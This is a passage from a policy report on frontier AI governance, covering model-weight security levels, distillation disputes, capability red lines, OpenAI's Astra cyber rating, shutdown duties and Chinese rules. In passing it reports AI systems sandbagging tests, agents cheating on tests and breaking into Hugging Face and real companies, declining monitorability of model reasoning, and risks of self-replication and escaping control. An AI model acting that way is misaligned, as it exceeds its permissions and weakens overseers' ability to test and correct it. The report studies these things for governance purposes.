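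RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral AI. In both cases someone with legitimate access seems to have shared the files, so better firewalls would not have helped much.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

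| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
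| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

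A company cannot make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. For example, even excellent encryption does little to protect model weights if an engineer with the keys takes a bribe.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime. A government that wrote the SL4 or SL5 list into law would be requiring measures that experts still disagree about.

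The lists also become outdated. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal by some of the people who developed the RAND levels. The proposal warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen less well-resourced attackers. A criminal gang with a good hacking model may now be able to carry out attacks that only a state could have managed in 2024. A company that completed the original SL3 list might therefore no longer stop the attackers SL3 describes. A minimum standard would last longer if it specified the type of attacker companies must stop and let regulators update the measures.

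### Which texts name an attacker or a level

The EU came close to adopting a fixed security level. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed signatories to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The draft also covered training code, training data and algorithmic insights critical to building the model.

The final text, published by the European Commission, dropped the level and instead has each signatory define its own security goal and name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that expects no state attack could leave states out, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

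The final Code partly makes up for this with a long list of measures. A signatory must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, keep a register of every device that stores them, check the backgrounds of staff who could access them, and limit how many people have direct access. It must also isolate the model, which the Code counts as a possible insider threat, so that it cannot copy itself out. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

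Several of the Code's measures appear in RAND's lists only at SL3 or SL4, including periodic integrity tests of staff and "confidential computing", which protects data even while the chip is using it. But the Code does not require independent layers of defence, and it qualifies some of the harder measures with "as appropriate". A signatory that did everything on the list would probably be near SL3. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how far their measures match guidance such as RAND's, so RAND's levels can still be used for comparison.

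California's SB 53 requires much less. A large developer's framework must describe how it stops "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. That phrase covers every possible attacker but doesn't commit the developer to stopping any particular kind. Security is also the easiest part of a framework to justify redacting, so possibly nobody outside the company, including the state, will read the details.

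New York and Illinois also include the security of model weights on their lists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The 2026 rewrite instead requires developers to describe their protections in detail.

| Text | Attackers it names | Level | What it asks of the developer |
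|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | Insiders | None | It "should" keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Insiders | None | Invest in safeguards for unreleased weights |
| EU Code, third draft (March 2025) | Well-resourced non-state attackers, and human or AI insiders | At least SL3 | Meet the level |
| EU Code, final (July 2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | Set by the company | Take the listed measures or equivalents |
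| SB 53 (2025) | "Internal or external parties" | None | Describe its practices and follow them |

The two oldest texts are the vaguest. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for an insider threat programme that matches the company's protection of its most valuable trade secrets, which is a low bar if the company's security is poor everywhere. The Seoul text on AGORA mentions "robust security controls" for unreleased weights but does not specify what they should withstand.

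### What level developers have reached

Eleven of the twelve company frameworks in METR's survey include commitments to secure model weights, and METR notes that companies generally promise stronger security for more dangerous models. There is much less evidence about the security these companies actually have.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' claims with the EU Code's measures, records that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its own "ASL-3" standard. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3. It also covers safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic designed its security requirements mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. The two standards' aims overlap a good deal, but a company's statement that it meets its own standard doesn't show that an outsider would place it at SL3.

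In her talk *Security*, the AI security specialist Lisa Thiergart said that the security level laboratories have reached is "not publicly stated anywhere". She added that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, although she expected companies to move them into data centres. A developer with weights on laptops would not meet RAND's SL2, which requires developers to keep weights only on servers.

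No developer is likely to have reached SL5. In 2024, RAND considered this impossible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and the Institute for Progress is still calling for a national "sprint" to reach that level. The best guess is that the leading American companies aim for roughly SL3 and that outsiders cannot tell which of them have reached it.

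### Why agreement would stop short of inspection

Security looks like one of the easiest duties to agree on. Eight of the nine texts that CSIS compared include it. A theft harms the developer first, so companies want to prevent it anyway, and governments want to keep their firms' models away from rivals. The main objection is that security hinders research. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

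The shared interest ends when a state has to help a rival. The NSA might help Anthropic keep out Chinese intelligence, but it will not help Moonshot AI secure its models. The intelligence agencies best able to help a company reach SL5 are also the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. If a treaty required SL5 everywhere, each major power would be asking foreign companies to lock out its own spies. In one partial precedent, the United States paid in the 1990s to secure nuclear weapons and material in the former Soviet Union, because it feared theft by terrorists or smaller states more than it feared Russia. Neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to fear the theft of its rival's AI models more than it fears the rival itself.

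Inspection is just as hard, because an inspector has to see a developer's defences, including where it stores each copy of the weights, and a foreign spy would want the same information. A more realistic arrangement would have a home regulator, or an auditor it approves, confirm the developer's security level and tell other governments only the result. Those governments would have to trust the result, but a government has less reason to lie about security than about a model's test results. If it certifies a company with poor security, its own country is the most likely to have a model stolen.

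A minimum standard could therefore require protection against criminals and insiders (roughly SL3) and leave defence against states to each country. The United States and China both have reasons to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, and neither would have to promise anything about its own espionage.

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the methods used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal those methods and proposes five further security levels for them. An employee can reveal a training technique in a short conversation, whereas terabytes of weights are much harder to carry out unnoticed. Weights are more practical to regulate, though a rival state might learn more from the techniques.

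### When the developer publishes the weights

A duty to guard weights serves no purpose for a model that anyone can download. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a published model, and the EU Code's security duty ends when a model is published. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral AI in France have built much of their business around open-weight models, so the duty would have little effect on them.

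The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if at least one downloadable model is more capable. This is partly sensible, since a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than a free one. But it means that the release of an open model in China can end a developer's security duty in Europe. If open models trailed closed ones by six months, a closed model would need protection for only about six months. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at, say, designing pathogens. A minimum standard should apply the exemption separately to each kind of danger.

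There are good reasons to publish weights. Independent researchers can study the model instead of relying on its developer's account. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a university can adapt it to a language that the big laboratories neglect. No foreign government can switch it off the way the US directive in effect switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. The third draft of the EU Code acknowledged that open-source models had helped the development of safe AI. Chinese and European governments would also understandably see a standard that discouraged publication as protectionism, because it would fall mainly on their firms and leave closed American ones alone.

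The case against publishing model weights is that it can't be undone and that users can remove the safeguards. For most models so far, the benefits of publishing probably outweigh these risks. The risks weigh more heavily for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, because one malicious user may be enough to cause great harm.

For open-weight developers, a useful duty would cover the decision to publish the weights. Before releasing them, a developer could test the model with its safeguards removed, as a thief would use it, and keep the weights secure until it has the results, so that it could still withhold them if the tests went badly. It could also offer the model through its own servers first, which the EU Code lists as an example of a safety measure.

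### Distillation

A company can also obtain some of a model's abilities without access to the weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its 38 methods of attack. Encrypting the weights does not prevent it, because distillation uses only the answers that the model gives in normal use.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They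 allegedly used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Some of the details look doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 only in September 2025, months after R1 came out. This may be a drafting error, and it doesn't affect the claims about the other five companies.

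China rejected the accusation within days, shortly before planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed it as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington is applying a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

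The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the complaint about hidden identities and broken terms. Those are mostly matters of contract and trade, so it isn't obvious that a safety standard should settle them. The remedies the agencies propose also have drawbacks. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

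Unlike someone who steals model weights, a company that distils a model is itself a developer, so a minimum standard could cover it. The new model may have the copied abilities without the original safeguards, and its training may have used too little compute to reach a legal threshold. China would probably not support a standard that banned distillation. A duty to test the finished model for dangerous abilities would apply however the company had trained it, provided the standard did not use compute alone to decide which developers it covers.

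## Capability red lines

A developer could publish a safety framework, accept every test and audit, report its accidents and guard its weights, and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. A red line prohibits an outcome like this directly, while most of the duties discussed so far only prescribe procedures. Some scientists and campaigners would build an international minimum standard around a few red lines and let each country decide more of the procedures.

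### What the proposals would forbid

Two civil society groups, CeSIA in France and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation. The signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, with less than four weeks left before that deadline.

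The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It gives examples but endorses none of them, and leaves scientists and diplomats to define the lines in later talks. This probably made it easier for people who want to ban quite different things to sign.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already produced an actual list in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems should not:

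1. "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance";
2. take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence";
3. "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons;
4. be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
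5. be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The scientists put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued later from Venice, says developers should make this case to their own country's authorities. States could enforce the standard by closing their markets to anyone who does not comply.

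In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposed a "Global Compact" that would cover only extreme risks and leave most national rules alone. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, lists the four risks in the report's terms:

- "offensive cyber capabilities powered by advanced AI systems";
- "AI-enabled facilitation of biological and chemical weapons development";
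- "large-scale persuasion and manipulation";
- "irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous AI systems".

These are categories of risk, so a government could accept all four without agreeing to prohibit anything. The list is also less settled than GCSP suggests when it says "nobody disputes" these risks. The American frontier laws leave out manipulation, and The Future Society's workshop report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), lists seven areas. Its additions include autonomous weapons, AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights. The workshop participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines.

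The most restrictive proposals would stop frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU's heavier duties begin, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train another model with that much compute, although people could keep using existing models.

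Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition, track down and monitor AI chips, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and that the plan would forgo some of AI's benefits and give up the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. But they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the plan depends on both countries joining.

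More than 60 campaign groups and individual experts want a worldwide pause on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) makes a narrower demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, that governments halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI self-improvement.

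### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The proposals mix bans on what people do with AI, bans on what a model does, and limits on what a model can do. These three kinds of rule require different evidence and would have different consequences.

| | Banned use | Banned behaviour | Capability level that stops development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An army lets AI decide on a nuclear launch | A model breaks into a computer without permission | A model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without guidance |
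| How to measure it | Observe what users do | Check logs afterwards, or try to provoke the behaviour in tests | Test the model before it causes harm |
| Who usually decides now | Courts and regulators, or nobody if the user is a state | The developer, which holds the logs | The developer |
| What could follow | A penalty for the user | Shutdown and an investigation | A pause until safeguards are ready, or a lasting ban |

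Bans on uses have the most diplomatic support. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but some of those states still run large surveillance systems. These bans are also poorly suited to a standard for developers, who can forbid a use in their terms of service but cannot see what an army does with a model on the army's own computers.

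Banned behaviour is easier to recognise. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples. A ban on these would plainly cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, although OpenAI had not intended it. If every such event led to a large fine, the companies that watched their models most closely would find the most violations and pay the most. A better rule would require the developer to stop the system and allow an investigation, and would reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

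A capability limit is the only one of these red lines that could stop a dangerous model before it has done anything, but it is also the hardest to word. The Global Call's banned behaviours include building systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation. Building a model that could copy itself but never did would break that rule, but not a ban on the act of copying.

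### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest capability threshold in the company's own framework. It paused some of the work and slowed development, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It also tightened its restrictions on testing the model, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026).

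On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, a rating it had given to no earlier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard, according to a passage of its framework quoted on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website. This is weaker than a red line because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers good enough.

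The company published the model's system card on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, and released the model immediately afterwards. About a month passed between the pause and the release, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The released version was limited to defensive work, and OpenAI planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI went further with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model designed to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes, for security teams it trusts.

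OpenAI may have followed its framework exactly. It had spent August on the safeguards, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work on securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning. But according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. One of the safeguards was therefore becoming less reliable as the model became more capable. OpenAI decided that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, and no outside body had to agree.

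Three months later, independent testing supported the rating. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated company network on every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in. The institute considers this result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

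The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do, not of what a customer could do with the public version.

Under OpenAI's approach, a dangerous ability is acceptable if the safeguards are strong enough. The Seoul commitments likewise define a risk as intolerable only if the company has not adequately reduced it. But the IDAIS line on cyberattacks makes no exception for safeguards. On a literal reading, GPT-6 Astra has probably crossed it, because a model that can break into well-protected systems without guidance can very likely cause serious financial losses.

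If IDAIS's list had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to withhold the model, and defenders would not have had it as a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. Whether this would have made the world safer depends largely on how soon another developer, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, would have matched its capabilities.

The case also creates a problem for OpenAI under the EU Code, which requires risk tiers to include at least one that no model has reached. Critical is the highest tier on OpenAI's cyber scale. Unless the company adds a higher tier, its next model could be far more capable without triggering any new decision.

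### Why rivals might agree

Supporters value red lines for their clarity. A "risk assessment" can mean one thing in California and another in the EU, but everyone understands a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. States could agree on such a ban without having the same courts, kind of auditors or view of free speech.

The drafts so far are less clear than this suggests. Four of the five IDAIS lines depend on a word such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". A chatbot that saves a chemist an afternoon has not "substantially" helped to build a weapon, and one that designs the whole weapon has, but the difficult cases will fall between these two. Negotiators could replace these words with named tests and scores, but the red line would then become a technical standard that most voters and politicians could not follow.

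The argument from shared fear is stronger, because even a government that wants to beat its rival doesn't want a terrorist group to design a pathogen. GCSP cites Scott Bessent's remark in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The Global Call's organisers point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, which hostile states negotiated during the Cold War.

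But governments can share a fear without making it their top priority. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. A red line that needed an international body to judge violations would therefore face American opposition.

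### Uncertain tests, ageing lines and secret programmes

Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot pass a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such trials would have to use harmless substitutes and would be slow and expensive.

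Even the reassuring part of his argument assumes that the model is trying to do well on tests. The Strategic Foresight Group's report cites early evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. IDAIS's fifth red line addresses this problem, but to enforce it, evaluators would need a reliable test for deception.

Uncertainty is a good reason not to treat one test score as proof of a violation. It is a weaker reason to have no limit, because a developer that releases an untested model is also judging its abilities, with less evidence.

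Red lines and the tests behind them also become outdated. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute had expected its test network to hold out "for a lot longer". In March 2024, self-improvement was mostly a hypothetical danger. Leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their own research, with human approval but less and less human assistance. The first IDAIS red line requires both approval and assistance, so a strict reading could soon forbid ordinary work at these companies. A red line on hacking ability could also become too strict if software makers fixed most serious flaws, because the same ability would then do less damage.

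Secret violations are the hardest problem. The Biological Weapons Convention, one of the campaigners' examples, took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but still ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention did provide for inspectors, and the campaign credits the body it created with overseeing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The comparison suggests that a ban without verification may mainly restrain states already willing to obey it.

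Verifying a capability limit from outside is particularly hard, because a dangerous model looks like any other large file. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which is why Scher and colleagues base their prohibition on compute. A letter that Fortune (2026) described in July also called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Inspectors might catch a secret project to train a huge new model, but they would be much less likely to notice a military laboratory teaching an existing model to attack power grids, because that could take far less compute.

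### Shutdown and human control

The Global Call also lists a "termination principle", under which nobody could develop a system that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a similar legal duty. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and promptly. The duty would have covered training, as well as the model and modified versions of it, but only if the developer controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off customers' use of their machines for training or running a covered model.

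California's SB 53 did not revive this duty. The ten topics that a large developer must cover in its framework do not include shutdown, and New York and Illinois use nearly the same list. A developer could choose to include shutdown in its incident response plan, and would then have to follow that plan.

This omission is hard to justify by vagueness, the usual objection to red lines, because an inspector could test the shutdown mechanism. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September by the sponsors of the three state laws, called recent cases of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "a warning shot". Shutdown would not have prevented those cases, but it would limit the damage from a model that its developer can still reach. Two months later, developers made a voluntary shutdown commitment in the Paris Declaration,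 so those companies would probably offer little new resistance to including the duty in an international standard.

The United States and China have both expressed support for human control of AI, but in different words. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

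The two governments' earlier agreement was narrower and firmer. In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The later statement's term "military decisions" covers everything from launching a missile to ordering fuel, and an officer who approves a machine-selected target every few seconds is arguably "involved". Neither statement requires anything of a company that builds frontier models. But both governments are willing to use the phrase "human control", which gives negotiators a starting point.

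### Thresholds that trigger a duty

Several proposals combine red lines with process duties. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed in 2024, would set rules by level of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems. Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Scholefield and colleagues would instead require audits once a compute threshold was crossed. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if the auditors found unacceptable risks. Under the September Call for Control, states might meet when a model crossed a capability threshold.

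A minimum standard could begin with a modest version of red lines. A developer would have to notify its government within 72 hours if it could not rule out that a model had reached an agreed level of cyber or biological ability. It could not release the model until a second institute had repeated the main tests, and participating states would meet within 30 days to discuss the results. OpenAI's announcement in early August would have started these steps. The meeting could have taken place as late as 6 September, three days after the system card, and the British confirmation would have had to come before the release instead of three months after it.

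The phrase "could not rule out" matters because it would make the duty more likely to apply when testing is poor. If the duty applied only after a test had proved a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid it by testing badly.

A trigger would also require less of a suspicious government than a prohibition would. A Chinese or American official could give notice that a national company had reached the threshold without admitting to a treaty breach. The weakness is that the meeting might end without a decision, as international meetings often do, while the developer waited for permission to release a product. States could address this by agreeing in advance that the pause would end on a fixed date unless the company's own government extended it. National governments would then have the final decision, which is probably the strongest arrangement that Washington or Beijing would accept. However,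 it would not stop a government that wanted the dangerous model for itself.

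## Frontier AI rules in China, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

Nearly every binding duty described so far comes from the EU or an American state. China and South Korea also have binding rules for AI developers, but China's mainly control the content that models produce for the public, and South Korea's carry tiny fines that the government has mostly suspended. Japan and the UAE rely on voluntary action. Many claims that other countries are adopting the same duties as the EU and American states treat a law, a committee's advice and a company's own policy as the same kind of evidence. For instance, GCSP writes that "China and the UAE have published frontier risk frameworks", but the Chinese documents are official guidance and a laboratory's proposal, and the Emirati one belongs to a single company, G42.

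### China's filing system

As of early November 2026, China had no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Its closest equivalent to a compulsory test before release is in the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has applied since August 2023. Article 17 requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before launching a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the company must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The paper's list does not mention help with weapons or loss of control.

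A technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these goals into tests across 31 categories of risk. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but a company preparing for the assessment has good reason to follow it. Among other requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions to pass.

A Western test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to do so would score well on the Chinese test and badly on the Western one. A harmless model that discusses Chinese politics freely could get the opposite results. Refusal rates are least informative for open-weight models because users can train them to stop refusing.

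The Interim Measures also leave out models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in-house for months without filing anything.

In legal form, though, the Chinese system is stronger than anything in the United States or Britain, because a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch. Zhang and colleagues argue that the system could be extended to severe risks. Adding a biological test to a compulsory assessment would probably be easier than creating one from nothing, as the United States would have to. China's priorities are more of an obstacle than its legal powers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

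### Severe risks in Chinese guidance

Chinese officials take severe risks seriously in their published documents. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. In the first edition, the committee could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

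In the 2025 edition, TC260 went further on weapons, warning that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and advising developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. Sheehan and Singer report that it also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. None of the three American frontier statutes requires a shutdown mechanism. TC260 also treats theft of a model's parameters as a risk, but it sets no security level that developers must reach.

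TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, describes AI in its preface as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. The committee calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. It added an appendix on agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. It also describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

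None of this binds developers. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told China's state broadcaster that the new framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that ignored it would therefore run some risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first framework, and some of them were in effect by October 2025. Those covered the labelling of AI-generated content, so they are little evidence of how soon China would regulate AI help with weapons.

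GCSP also claims that TC260's framework has a tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. This looks wrong for the edition that was current when GCSP made the claim. SESEC's summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, describes five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. It gives no compute figure. Negotiators who proposed a compute threshold would be asking China to accept a new criterion.

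央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that an official research institute describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This resembles Western audit proposals. But a CAC official told the same outlet that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers choose whether to commission outside assessments.

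Some Chinese institutes already test models for dangerous abilities, though no law requires them to. In November 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk also depends on how much a model helps a novice, so Chinese and American testers could discuss this shared concern.

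### What a Chinese developer must report

China's fastest reporting duty comes from cybersecurity law. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, a company that runs a network generally has four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The duty covers incidents that harm networks, data or the services that depend on them. A large theft of model weights might well qualify. A model's deception of its developers probably would not if it disrupted nothing, although California requires a report if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Interim Measures separately require providers to report illegal content they discover.

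GCSP says that China's frameworks "require rapid reporting of serious incidents", which does not distinguish these laws from a guide that TC260 issued in September 2025 and that only advises companies on AI emergencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

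China's emergency planning may offer more common ground. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this threshold consistent with both the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan and California's SB 53. Negotiators could probably agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on which near misses a company must report.

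### Promises by Chinese companies

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it. The wording is vague enough that an outsider would struggle to show a breach. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not publish the results.

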